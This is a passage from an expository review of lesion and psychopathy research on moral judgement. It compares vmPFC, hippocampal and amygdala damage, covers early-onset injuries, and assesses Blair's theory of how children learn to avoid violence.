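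Quinlan and Cohen also object that the damage in these patients reached a frontal area that Greene had linked to controlled, utilitarian judgement, so on his theory it should have made utilitarian responses less common. Defenders could reply that the patients lost some control and even more of their reluctance to harm, but the theory does not specify how much of each loss to expect.

### Failed attempts to harm

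Liane Young and colleagues found that patients with vmPFC damage also judge attempted harms more leniently than other people do. These include attempted murder, as in the earlier example of the woman who puts a harmless powder into a friend's coffee, believing it is poison. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a 2018 review, concludes that these patients judge accidents abnormally as well, because they rely mainly on the outcome rather than the intention.

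A reliance on outcomes could explain both sets of results. The patients would approve of pushing the man because more people survive, and excuse the poisoner because nobody dies. The review attributes this reliance to difficulty considering anything beyond their current experience, such as other people's intentions. But this explanation does not fit the dilemmas well, because the five people on the track are just as imaginary as the man on the bridge. Messimeris and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that people need the vmPFC to combine intention and outcome into one moral value. If so, a patient might know that the woman meant to kill her friend but give that fact too little weight.

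### Working for another person's reward

None of these answers required the patients to give anything up. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) instead measured how much physical effort people would make to benefit someone else. They tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Most earlier experiments on this rare injury had fewer than ten patients.

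Each participant first squeezed a hand grip as hard as possible, and the researchers scaled the rest of the task to that maximum so that weaker people would not be at a disadvantage. On every trial the participant could rest for one credit or work for two to ten credits by squeezing at 30% to 70% of their maximum for at least one second. The credits became money, which went to the participant on half of the trials and to an anonymous stranger on the other half.

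The grip task avoids a weakness of the dictator game. In the dictator game, a player who gives less keeps more, so a small gift might reflect a stronger desire for money rather than weaker concern for the other player. In the grip task, a participant who refuses to work for the stranger gains only rest.

| Patients with vmPFC damage compared with | Money for the stranger | Money for themselves |
|---|---|---|
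| Healthy people: credits earned | 27% fewer | 5% fewer (not significant) |
| Patients with other damage: credits earned | 24% fewer | The same |
| Healthy people: odds ratio for choosing to work | 0.33 | 0.91 (not significant) |
| Patients with other damage: odds ratio for choosing to work | 0.23 | 1.01 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 0.33 means that if a healthy person chose to work for the stranger on 80% of trials, a patient would do so on about 57%. Judging by the standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The data on participants working for themselves were about three times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, which modestly supports the idea that this ability was intact in the patients.

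The researchers also fitted a model in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

value = *R* − *K* × *E*²

Here *R* is the reward, *E* is the level of effort, and *K* measures how strongly effort deters the person. Each person had one *K* for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. The *K* for the stranger's rewards was about 2.2 times as high in patients with vmPFC damage as in patients with other damage, while the *K* for their own rewards was almost identical in the two groups.

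Suppose an offer is worth 6 credits and requires level 4 effort. A person with a *K* of 0.15 values it at 6 − 0.15 × 16 = 3.6, which is more than the single credit for resting, so they work. A person with a *K* of 0.33 values it at 0.72, so they rest, even though they understand the offer and can make the effort. Healthy people also had a higher *K* for the stranger than for themselves, so the damage seems to have exaggerated an ordinary bias.

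The patients also followed through less often after deciding to help. When they chose to work, they reached the required force on 95% of trials for themselves but 87% of trials for the stranger, while healthy people succeeded on about 97% of both. Weakness is an unlikely explanation, since the patients usually succeeded when working for themselves. Lockwood and colleagues call this failure to follow through "superficial prosociality". They write in their abstract that the patients exerted less force than both comparison groups, but the difference from patients with other brain damage was not significant.

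The damage reduced people's willingness to help, but it also changed how they responded to effort in general. Healthy people accepted 92% of the easiest offers and the vmPFC patients accepted 81%, regardless of who would receive the money, but the groups were almost equally willing to accept the hardest offers.

These findings also make it harder to interpret the patients' answers to dilemmas as a sign of concern for the greater good. Someone who cared more about overall welfare should work harder for a stranger, especially when it takes only a squeeze of the hand. The comparison is indirect because different patients took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that a utilitarian response after vmPFC damage reflects less reluctance to do harm rather than more concern for the people saved.

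### Medial and lateral damage

With this many patients, Lockwood and colleagues could also compare damage in different parts of the vmPFC. They used voxel-based lesion mapping, which compares, for each voxel, the behaviour of patients whose lesions include it with that of patients whose lesions do not. They considered only voxels damaged in at least five patients.

Across 45 patients, damage near the midline, in areas 14 and 25, was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger and more willingness to work for oneself. Among the 25 vmPFC patients alone, damage further to the side, in area 13, had the opposite associations. The overall finding of no change in working for oneself could therefore be an average of two opposite effects.

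The evidence that medial vmPFC damage reduces helping is stronger than the evidence that lateral damage increases it. Patients with mainly lateral damage were compared with patients who had damage elsewhere in the vmPFC, not with healthy people. Because medial damage reduces helping, the lateral group would seem relatively generous in this comparison even if their own injuries had no effect.

### Learning what helps someone else

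In the grip task, participants know exactly what their effort will achieve, but in daily life people often have to learn which actions help. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, tested this kind of learning in 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In some blocks the points became money for the participant, in others they became money for a stranger, and in the rest they were worth nothing.

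The blocks with worthless points show how well a person learns when nothing is at stake. Compared with both other groups, the vmPFC patients were less accurate when learning for the stranger than when learning for nobody. The researchers modelled their choices with the learning rule described earlier, but with separate learning rates for results that were better and worse than expected. When the patients learned for the stranger, their rate for better-than-expected results was unusually low compared with learning for nobody, and their rate for worse-than-expected results was unusually high compared with learning for themselves.

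For example, suppose a person estimates that the better symbol wins 60% of the time. If their learning rate is 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones, a win raises the estimate only to 64%, but a loss lowers it to 42%. After some bad luck, they may give up on the symbol that would help the stranger more.

The damage also affected learning for oneself. Unlike the other groups, the vmPFC patients learned no better for themselves than for nobody. Lesion mapping linked the specific problem with learning for others to the subgenual cingulate cortex, which includes area 25, and to a neighbouring part of the anterior cingulate.

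This might mean that a person can lose both the motivation to help others and the ability to learn what helps them. But people who care less about a stranger's winnings may also pay less attention to them, in which case the two deficits have a common cause. The two experiments are probably not independent, because most of the researchers worked on both and patients with this injury are rare. The vmPFC patients also rated their own empathy about as highly as the other groups did, although relatives and clinicians had reported a severe loss of empathy in five of the six patients who gave utilitarian responses. Patients may not notice this loss, so their self-reports may be a poor measure of it.

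### Why vmPFC patients reject unfair offers

Early experiments found that patients with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people. Blunted emotions might be expected to make a person accept any offer, since refusing means getting nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both this result and the utilitarian responses to moral dilemmas. It points out that the players gained or lost real money, while the people answering dilemmas faced no consequences.

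Koenigs and colleagues argue that patients with vmPFC damage usually feel little compassion or guilt but become irritable when someone frustrates them personally. On this account, dilemmas about harm to other people would cause them little emotion, while an unfair offer would provoke them. However, according to Messimeris and colleagues, patients who rejected more offers reported normal levels of anger about them, which counts against this explanation.

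Another possibility is that the patients valued the money less. In one of the experiments that Messimeris and colleagues review, patients rejected more unfair offers only when the money was an abstract sum that they would receive later. When they could see the cash, they rejected offers at a normal rate. Suppose a player would give up at most £1.50 to reject an unfair split of £10. The player accepts an offer of £2, but if a promise of £2 feels worth only £1, the same player rejects it without being any angrier. A higher rejection rate could therefore come from greater anger or from valuing the money less.

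Even the basic finding is uncertain, because in a more recent experiment vmPFC patients were more willing than other people to accept unfair offers. Results from other games are mixed too. Patients gave less than other people to strangers in the dictator game, including strangers who were suffering, and returned less money to people who had trusted them. But in one experiment they contributed more to a shared pot. The patients' behaviour depends so much on the task that neither "cold" nor "hot-tempered" describes them well.

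### The opposite pattern after hippocampal damage

The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, supports memory for events and the ability to imagine scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the Iowa scenarios to five men whose hippocampi had both shrunk after an autoimmune illness, and to 11 healthy men. The patients had poor memory for events, but their reasoning, language and amygdala size were normal.

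In the hard personal dilemmas, the patients approved the sacrifice 33.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the healthy men. The two groups gave similar answers to all the other scenarios, so the patients could evidently follow the stories. When asked afterwards how they had decided, most healthy men described imagining the scene and weighing the benefits, and some had worked out rules, such as sacrificing a person who was already dying. The patients mostly said they had followed a gut feeling against harming anybody.

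McCormick and colleagues propose that imagining the people who would survive helps healthy people overcome their first reaction, and that someone who cannot picture this future is left with that reaction. The patients' skin conductance was also higher than the healthy men's, which the researchers take as a sign of a strong emotional response to the task. But it was higher for every kind of scenario, including one about which path to take with a turnip harvester. The increase may therefore reflect general tension, for instance in people who know their memory is poor, rather than a stronger reaction to harm.

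Other researchers have not consistently found this pattern. van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, describe an experiment in which patients with damage that included the hippocampus gave normal answers as a group, although a minority gave many more utilitarian ones. In another experiment, patients with a smaller hippocampus and a smaller amygdala on one side gave fewer utilitarian responses, but a patient with hippocampal damage and a smaller amygdala on both sides gave more. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the first group answered differently because the researchers asked what was morally acceptable rather than what the patients would do, which may have aroused less emotion.

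### Damage to the basolateral amygdala

The basolateral amygdala, the largest part of the amygdala, exchanges signals with the vmPFC. In rats, it supports choices based on the expected outcome, while the central and medial parts of the amygdala support habits. If the same is true in people, someone without a basolateral amygdala should judge sacrificing someone to save others by how bad the act feels and largely ignore how many people it saves.

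van Honk and colleagues tested this prediction in five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that had left calcium deposits in the basolateral amygdala on both sides and spared the rest. They compared them with 11 healthy people from the same region, of similar age, IQ, income and religion. A local assistant who spoke the participants' dialect of Afrikaans presented the Iowa scenarios in translation.

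The patients answered the non-moral scenarios normally. In dilemmas where somebody would die so that others could live, they approved the sacrifice 61 percentage points less often than the healthy group, and the two groups' scores did not overlap. All the healthy participants said they would divert the trolley, and none of the patients said so. In a scenario about testing a vaccine, all but one of the healthy participants would sacrifice one person to save millions, and none of the patients would. This effect was as clear for indirect harm as for direct harm, unlike the effect in the Iowa patients.

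The researchers conclude that the patients could no longer use outcomes to make moral choices. But in interviews the patients understood what would happen in the trolley case, and four of the five said they could not go through with the sacrifice because it was too distressing or painful. A stronger aversion to killing would explain this at least as well as an inability to weigh outcomes. Much like the healthy group, more than half of the patients also approved a policy of encouraging vaccination that would make a few unidentified people ill, so they could accept some harm for a larger benefit.

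Van Honk and colleagues' theory allows for both explanations, because they think the basolateral amygdala normally restrains the vmPFC and the rest of the amygdala. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* provides some evidence for this. It reports a scanning experiment on five people with the same kind of damage. While they looked at threatening faces and bodies, their vmPFC and neighbouring areas were more active than those of healthy people, and the front of the temporal lobe was less active. If losing one component makes another more active, then the components are not fully separable, and the refusals may come from the overactive component.

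The disease is also genetic, so other parts of the brain may have adapted over many years. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) found that two patients with the disease were swayed as much as healthy people by whether a choice was described as a gain or a loss, although brain scans had linked this bias to the amygdala. The researchers concluded that either the amygdala does not cause the bias or the disease is not a pure model of amygdala damage.

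People with basolateral amygdala damage are not consistently kinder either. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (2025), Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues asked five patients and 16 healthy people to name eight people they knew or might meet, from the person they were closest to (distance 1) to a random stranger (distance 100). Participants then decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. Everyone gave less to more distant people, but the patients gave less overall and their giving fell more steeply with distance. Empathy, personality and social network size did not explain the difference. The researchers say in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that the patients were still willing to help the people closest to them.

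So people who refuse to kill a stranger, even to save millions, may also share little money with strangers. This further suggests that people can be averse to harming others without being generous, although the killing was imaginary. But Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues had earlier found what looks like the opposite in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*. In a trust game, where players hand money to strangers who may return some of it, the patients handed over about twice as much as healthy people and did not expect a fair return. Perhaps the patients are bad at adjusting their giving to the relationship, and so give too much in one setting and too little in another. With groups this small, the conflict might just as well be due to the particular people who took part.

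*Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, a 2026 paper with a larger sample, compared 20 patients with amygdala damage, 20 patients with other brain damage and 24 healthy people as they chose between cards that called for empathy and cards that did not. The amygdala patients were as motivated to empathise as the others. The main difference was that the comparison groups found sharing feelings more unpleasant than the alternative, while the amygdala patients did not.

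### Is this a double dissociation?

Patients with vmPFC damage approve more sacrifices than other people, while patients with damage to the hippocampus or basolateral amygdala approve fewer in at least some experiments. These opposite effects resemble a double dissociation between an aversion to harm and a concern for outcomes.

Strictly speaking, this pattern is weaker than a double dissociation, which requires two abilities. Here there is one task and one score, which rises after some injuries and falls after others. The pattern rules out the idea that any brain damage makes people answer dilemmas worse in the same way. But it is compatible with a single bias against acting, like the one in Quinlan and Cohen's preferred theory, that some injuries weaken and others strengthen.

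Process dissociation, which estimates concern for outcomes (*U*) and aversion to harm (*D*) separately, could in principle settle the matter, but the Iowa scenarios are not suitable for it. The method needs scenarios in which harm does not lead to a better overall outcome, and the closest in the Iowa set are the selfish acts, such as abandoning the baby. Both the vmPFC and the hippocampal patients refused all of these. If a person always refuses such harms, the equations give *D* = 1 however they answer the hard dilemmas. Every difference between the groups then appears as a difference in *U*, even if the real cause is a change in harm aversion.

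The size of the contrast is also uncertain because the experiments took place in different countries. McCormick and colleagues found a significant difference between their patients and the six from Iowa, who had approved the hard sacrifices 70.5% of the time. But we can estimate that Iowa's healthy group approved them about 34% of the time. The Iowa patients' odds of approval were 70.5 ÷ 29.5, or 2.39, and dividing by the odds ratio of 4.70 gives odds of 0.51 for the healthy group.

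| Damage | Patients who took part | Patients' approval in hard personal dilemmas | Approval by their own healthy comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC (Iowa) | 6 | 70.5% | About 34% |
| Hippocampus (London) | 5 | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The hippocampal patients in London answered almost exactly like healthy people in Iowa, and the vmPFC patients in Iowa answered much like healthy men in London. Each patient group still differed from its own comparison group, which is the fairer test. But whatever made the healthy groups differ by 31 percentage points, perhaps culture, sex or how the researchers ran the task, had about as large an effect as the brain damage. A convincing double dissociation would need both kinds of patient in one experiment, with dilemmas that can separate *U* from *D*.

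### Small samples and mixed lesions

With five or six patients, an experiment can easily miss an effect or exaggerate one. If an injury changes moral behaviour in a quarter of the people who have it, the chance that none of six patients shows the change is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, whereas for 25 patients it is less than 0.1%. Conversely, one patient who was unusually ruthless even before the injury makes up a sixth of a six-person group but only 4% of a group of 25.

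Differences in the location of the damage can also produce conflicting results. If medial vmPFC damage lowered the share of offers a person accepts on a stranger's behalf by 20 percentage points, and lateral damage raised it by 10, a group with five medial patients and one lateral patient would show an average drop of 15 points. A group with two medial and four lateral patients would show no average change. Two teams that each tested one of these groups would draw opposite conclusions about whether the vmPFC matters for helping, although both would accurately describe their patients as having vmPFC damage.

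Messimeris and colleagues add that the cause of an injury affects its location and consequences. Surgery on tumours near the eye sockets tends to damage both sides of the brain, further forward, while burst or blocked blood vessels often damage one side, further back. Unlike a stroke, a slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to compensate before surgery. Most patients in the experiments they review had damage on only one side, so the intact side may have compensated for some of the loss. Few researchers compared vmPFC patients with people who had damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, so it is hard to tell whether an effect is specific to the vmPFC.

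Rare injuries also mean that the same people take part in many experiments. The South Africans who refused to sacrifice anyone had also invested generously in the trust game, and the five people in the later experiment on sharing money may well have come from the same group. Testing them again can show that their behaviour is stable, but researchers need to test new patients to learn whether it is typical of the injury.

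## Early brain damage, psychopathy and autism

Most of the patients in those experiments suffered brain damage as adults, after decades of learning which acts count as cruel, unfair or rude. Their behaviour therefore shows what the damaged area does for someone who already has this knowledge. The same area might also matter while a child is learning to behave well. Researchers can investigate this by comparing people who suffered similar damage at different ages.

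| If people need a component to... | Damage in early childhood should... | Damage in adulthood should... |
|---|---|---|
| Learn moral behaviour | Impair it | Leave it mostly intact |
| Carry it out after learning it | Impair it | Impair it about as much |
| Do both | Impair it severely | Impair it less |

### Two people injured in infancy

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. The first, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly, abused people verbally and physically, and was in and out of treatment centres. She later became a mother and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The second, a man of 23, had a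 tumour removed from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He stole, lied without any obvious motive, threatened people and occasionally assaulted them. Neither patient expressed guilt. Both had grown up in stable homes with attentive parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

The patients had normal intelligence, but they did badly in a card game that tests whether people learn from reward and punishment. Two of the decks paid $100 a card, but losses of $1,250 in every ten cards left a net loss of $250. The other two paid only $50 a card, but their smaller losses left a net gain of $250 per ten cards. Healthy players gradually come to prefer the second pair and start to sweat slightly before choosing a risky card. The two patients never developed the preference or the sweating. People whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood fail in the same way, so this impairment does not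 seem to depend on age at injury.

However, moral reasoning did differ with age at injury. In an interview designed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, Anderson's team asked the two patients whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and scored the reasons they gave. The patients reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. Patients injured as adults generally reason at a normal adult level. Greene and Haidt (2002) contrast the pair, who hurt other people and had a poor knowledge of moral norms, with patients like the accountant EVR, who mostly hurt themselves.

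Anderson and colleagues concluded that the patients may never have acquired the knowledge that moral behaviour requires. Two cases are too few to establish this, particularly as the injuries differed. The woman had damage on both sides, including the vmPFC, while the man's damage was confined to the right and extended to the outer part of the frontal lobe.

### Comparing early and adult damage

Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues tested the idea on a larger group in 2014. Ulu (2014) reports in *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* that they studied eight people whose vmPFC was damaged by the age of 16, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, six with adult vmPFC damage and 12 healthy people. The participants responded to the same 50 scenarios that Koenigs and colleagues had used. This time the researchers separated selfish acts, such as harming an annoying boss, from acts that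 break a rule to help someone, such as lying to protect others from injury.

The early vmPFC group approved the selfish acts significantly more often than any other group. One patient said it would be fine to lie on a CV. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), people injured before the age of five approved the largest number of selfish acts, those injured between eight and 17 approved fewer, and those injured as adults rarely approved any, much like healthy people. Yet the early group was as willing as the other groups to break a minor rule to help someone else. Taber-Thomas and colleagues infer that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight when it conflicts with their own interests.

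These results suggest that people need the vmPFC to learn some parts of moral behaviour and to carry out others. People whose vmPFC is damaged in adulthood still refuse to harm others for personal gain, so the area seems necessary for acquiring that refusal but not for maintaining it. Damage in adulthood does change answers to the hard sacrificial dilemmas, and the hand-grip experiment showed that it also reduces the effort people make for a stranger. Those parts of moral behaviour seem to depend on the vmPFC throughout life.

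Although the study compared four groups, its evidence is limited. Splitting eight patients by age leaves only a few in each band. Koenigs and colleagues had already tested the six adult patients, who were 43 to 66 at the time, while the early group was 17 to 37. The nine people with early damage elsewhere are therefore the most useful comparison, because they make it less likely that any childhood brain injury would have the same effect.

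Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*, reviewed 27 studies and also concluded that earlier injuries cause greater impairment. They report that people injured by the age of four reasoned as adults at the lowest of Kohlberg's three levels, and that people injured later in childhood did somewhat better. In their list of individual cases, however, someone injured at seven is on the lowest level, and one of the people injured by the age of four is on the level above.

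Group comparisons offer better support. One of them, *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions*, covered 15 patients aged 8 to 16, and Lloyd and colleagues report that those injured earlier gave less mature moral reasons. The results for injuries in adolescence are mixed. In two experiments, injured teenagers resembled their healthy peers more in their choices than in their reasons, which suggests that they could recognise the right option but not explain it well.

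### A boy born with a malformed vmPFC

Even when an injury occurs at three months, the infant's brain may already have begun to develop normally. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a boy, B.W., whose left vmPFC formed abnormally before birth. He developed normally until he was four, when he began having seizures. At six he started to steal, lie and disobey. His parents noticed that he would repeat an offence the day after they punished him for it.

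His behaviour grew much worse at 11. He set fire to items in his family's church, threatened his mother with a knife and persuaded friends to steal money from their parents for him. After his father restrained him from hurting a sibling, he waited a day, crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. His father said he did it "in cold blood, without any emotion". His parents' answers to a questionnaire about callous, narcissistic and impulsive traits gave him a score of 32, compared with 10 or 11 for the three siblings they rated.

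B.W. reasoned about Kohlberg's dilemmas mainly in terms of what would happen to him. But he correctly judged that moral wrongs are worse than breaches of convention, and gave pain as the reason not to punch somebody in the face. He therefore had at least some moral knowledge, even though his behaviour suggested that he lacked it.

The case has two important weaknesses. First, when surgeons removed tissue to stop the seizures, they found abnormal cells in the left amygdala and the nearby temporal lobe, which brain scans had missed. Boes and colleagues argue that such abnormalities are common in people with this type of epilepsy and rarely occur with behaviour this bad, so the vmPFC is probably at least part of the cause. Second, B.W. had seizures for years and took several drugs that affect the brain. Comparing him with his siblings helps rule out poor parenting and, less securely, an inherited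 tendency, since siblings share only some of their genes.

### Why early damage might be worse

Children often recover from brain injuries better than adults do. People who lose the entire left side of the cortex in infancy tend to have milder problems with language than Anderson's patients had with social behaviour. Researchers have offered several explanations for why damage to the vmPFC might be an exception.

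The simplest explanation is that early damage keeps the child from learning moral lessons. Taber-Thomas and colleagues give the example of a child who grabs a toy, sees the other child's reaction and gets told off by a parent. If the vmPFC helps to attach an unpleasant feeling to the act, a child with vmPFC damage learns little from the same episode. Someone injured as an adult has already learned the lesson and can still draw on it.

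Boes and colleagues add that other brain areas may need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally. A small early injury could then affect much more of the brain than the scan shows. In support, they cite a patient whose left prefrontal cortex was injured at age seven and who later had abnormal blood flow on both sides. They also point to two adults who had few or no problems in daily life, despite vmPFC injuries in the same place as B.W.'s and of about the same size.

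Other people's reactions could worsen the effects of early brain damage. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) describes how people whose behaviour changes after a head injury lose friends, and with them the chance to practise social skills and get useful feedback. This would presumably do more harm to a child, who has more left to learn.

These explanations have different implications for treatment. If the problem is missed lessons, a different way of teaching might work, and Anderson's team suggested changing the balance of reward and punishment, perhaps with the help of drugs. If the rest of the brain has developed abnormally, teaching might not be enough. The explanations are hard to separate, partly because the effects take years to appear. A researcher who tested B.W. at four might have found nothing wrong with his behaviour.

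### How children might learn to avoid hurting people

Anderson's patients and B.W. resemble people with psychopathy, a lasting lack of empathy and guilt combined with antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, which they score from an interview and the person's records. Psychopathy begins early in life, but most people with it have no visible brain injury. The psychologist James Blair proposed that they lack a mechanism that normally teaches children to avoid violence. *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*, by Blair, Marsh and colleagues, describes how this mechanism would work.

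1. A child hits another child, who cries or looks frightened.
2. The victim's distress triggers an automatic reaction in the attacker, who becomes aroused, pays attention and tends to freeze.
3. This reaction is unpleasant, and the attacker's brain associates it with the act that caused the distress.
4. After enough episodes, the mere thought of hitting somebody becomes unpleasant, and the child avoids doing it.

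Blair took the idea from social animals that break off an attack when their opponent shows submission. The mechanism doesn't require mentalising, because the child only has to react to a face or a cry. In a later version of the theory, the amygdala learns the association and the orbitofrontal cortex uses it to choose what to do.

From about the age of three, children distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts the victim. On Blair's account, the thought of hitting produces an unpleasant feeling that a teacher's permission does not change. Someone who never acquired that feeling would have only the rule to go on, so the theory predicts that they would treat hitting like talking in class.

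The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that the mechanism cannot explain judgements of wrongness. An earthquake causes distress, but nobody thinks it did something wrong. Blair and colleagues answer that distress makes an event seem bad, and that people judge it wrong when they also see an intention to cause harm. On their account, people need mentalising for the full judgement, but not for the underlying aversion.

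*Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (Blair, 2005) compares this account with three others, which attribute psychopathy to a frontal lobe problem, weak fear, or difficulty in shifting attention away from a current goal. All of these problems could produce similar behaviour. A child who feels little fear, for example, would also learn little from punishment. *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) argues more broadly that the same behaviour can have different developmental histories, so a theory has to explain how it arose as well as what it looks like.

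### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Blair tested the prediction in 1995 on ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. Unlike the other patients, the psychopaths did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they mentioned the victim's suffering less often when they explained their answers.

Blair had predicted that the psychopaths would treat hitting like talking in class. However, they treated talking in class like hitting, and said it would be wrong even if the rules allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to show the staff how much they respected rules. This is plausible for people who hope to be released, but if so, their answers reflected the impression they wanted to make and don't show whether they knew the difference.

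Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to solve this problem in 2012. They told 109 prisoners that ordinary people regard half of the acts on a list as wrong even when no rule forbids them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Calling everything immoral would no longer help, because it would be wrong for half of the list. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but some of the checklist's subscores and IQ did.

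The experiment undermines the claim that psychopaths don't know which acts other people consider immoral. It is weaker evidence about their own opinions, since a person could know that society condemns an act without condemning it themselves. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues covers a wider range of tasks and found that psychopathy correlated only weakly with moral judgement, at between 0.1 and 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 would mean that psychopathy accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

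Some researchers doubt that psychopaths have any significant impairment in moral judgement. Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found that psychopaths' moral judgements were mostly similar to other people's. The classification task may also be a poor test. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues reported in 2007 that many ordinary people thought it was acceptable for a ship's captain to whip sailors when that was normal practice, even though whipping obviously harms someone. If healthy adults sometimes treat harm as a matter of convention, doing so is not a clear sign of a missing mechanism.

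The failure of this test undermines the idea that we can detect a psychopath's missing aversion to hurting people by asking them to classify rules. It doesn't refute Blair's theory of how children learn to avoid hurting people, because a psychopath might learn the difference between moral and conventional rules from other people, without ever feeling the aversion that usually accompanies it.

### Knowing, caring and acting

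Many of these findings make more sense if we separate knowing that an act is wrong, caring about the people it would hurt, and acting accordingly. B.W. knew that punching someone causes pain and that this is a reason not to do it, but he did not seem to care. Tuck and Glenn (2021), in *Cultivating conscience*, describe a similar pattern in children with callous traits, who can work out what others think and feel but are not moved by it. When these children see someone suffering, their amygdala, insula and anterior cingulate cortex respond less.

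A person may also care about others and still fail to control their own behaviour. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* (Bahia, Takada and colleagues, 2013) describes a man who was nine when a sawmill machine flung an iron bar at his head. The injury damaged his vmPFC on both sides and much of his right DLPFC. He had been a polite boy and an excellent student, but became disobedient and quarrelsome. As an adult he punched his teenage son over something trivial, and then felt so bad that he thought of suicide. He avoided apologising to friends he had attacked, because he was afraid that if they reproached him he would attack them again.

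This man's guilt distinguishes him sharply from Anderson's patients. He may have kept the capacity for guilt because he had already learned most social rules by the age of nine, or because the injury spared much of his left frontal lobe. One case can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that frontal damage in childhood can leave a person with a conscience and little ability to follow it.

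Head injuries in general seem to affect emotional empathy more or less independently of thinking. Williams and colleagues cite a finding that about 61% of 89 people with traumatic brain injury reported low emotional empathy, compared with 31% of healthy people. The injured people's empathy scores were unrelated to their verbal ability or to how flexibly they could think.

This separation also complicates blame. Levy (2014) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that psychopaths do not deserve full blame even if they know what morality requires, because their actions lack the kind of content that would justify it.

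### Brain structure and treatment

EBRAINS's *New study identifies brain networks underlying psychopathy* describes a 2025 study of 39 men with psychopathy. Those with higher scores for an antisocial lifestyle had less tissue in many brain areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and several deep structures. Traits such as lying and a lack of empathy had a weaker and less consistent link with reduced tissue, although we might expect callousness to show the clearest differences if psychopathy mainly involves a lack of caring. The men also had smaller brains overall than a matched comparison group.

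The reduced brain volume associated with an antisocial lifestyle might be a cause or an effect of it. Years of drug use, fights and head injuries could all reduce brain volume. The affected areas are also too widespread to suggest that a single component is missing.

Attempts at treatment could provide stronger evidence, because researchers change something and then look for a change in behaviour. Tuck and Glenn conclude that no truly effective treatment exists for people with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy. They think the usual therapies fail because they try to correct reasoning, which is often intact, rather than address the lack of feeling. They propose treatments that would act on the brain to elicit the missing feelings, and would make these treatments compulsory in some cases.

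The best-known evidence on reoffending comes from a Canadian maximum-security hospital, where patients ran much of an intensive group therapy programme. Marnie Rice and colleagues reported in 1992 that 77% of the psychopaths who went through it later committed violent offences, compared with 55% of similar psychopaths who went to prison. Offenders who were not psychopaths did better after the programme than after prison. One interpretation is that the therapy taught psychopaths to understand and manipulate people without making them care. But the programme forced patients to take part and gave them mind-altering drugs, so it is not a fair test of modern treatment.

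Results for young offenders are more encouraging. Michael Caldwell and colleagues followed teenagers with many psychopathic traits after an intensive programme at the Mendota centre in Wisconsin. Over two years, they were less likely to commit serious violence than similar teenagers who had received ordinary treatment. Caldwell's team did not assign the teenagers at random, but they adjusted for the differences they could measure. A 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues found little support for the common belief that psychopaths are untreatable. Treatment may therefore reduce reoffending, at least in the young, but it may do so by changing incentives and habits, so a drop in violence would not show that the person had started to care about others.

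### Autism as a comparison

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and usually involves strong, narrow interests. Autistic people often find mentalising, or working out what others think, difficult. If children need mentalising to develop an aversion to hurting others, autism should impair that aversion. Blair's theory predicts that it does not, because reacting to someone's tears does not require working out their thoughts.

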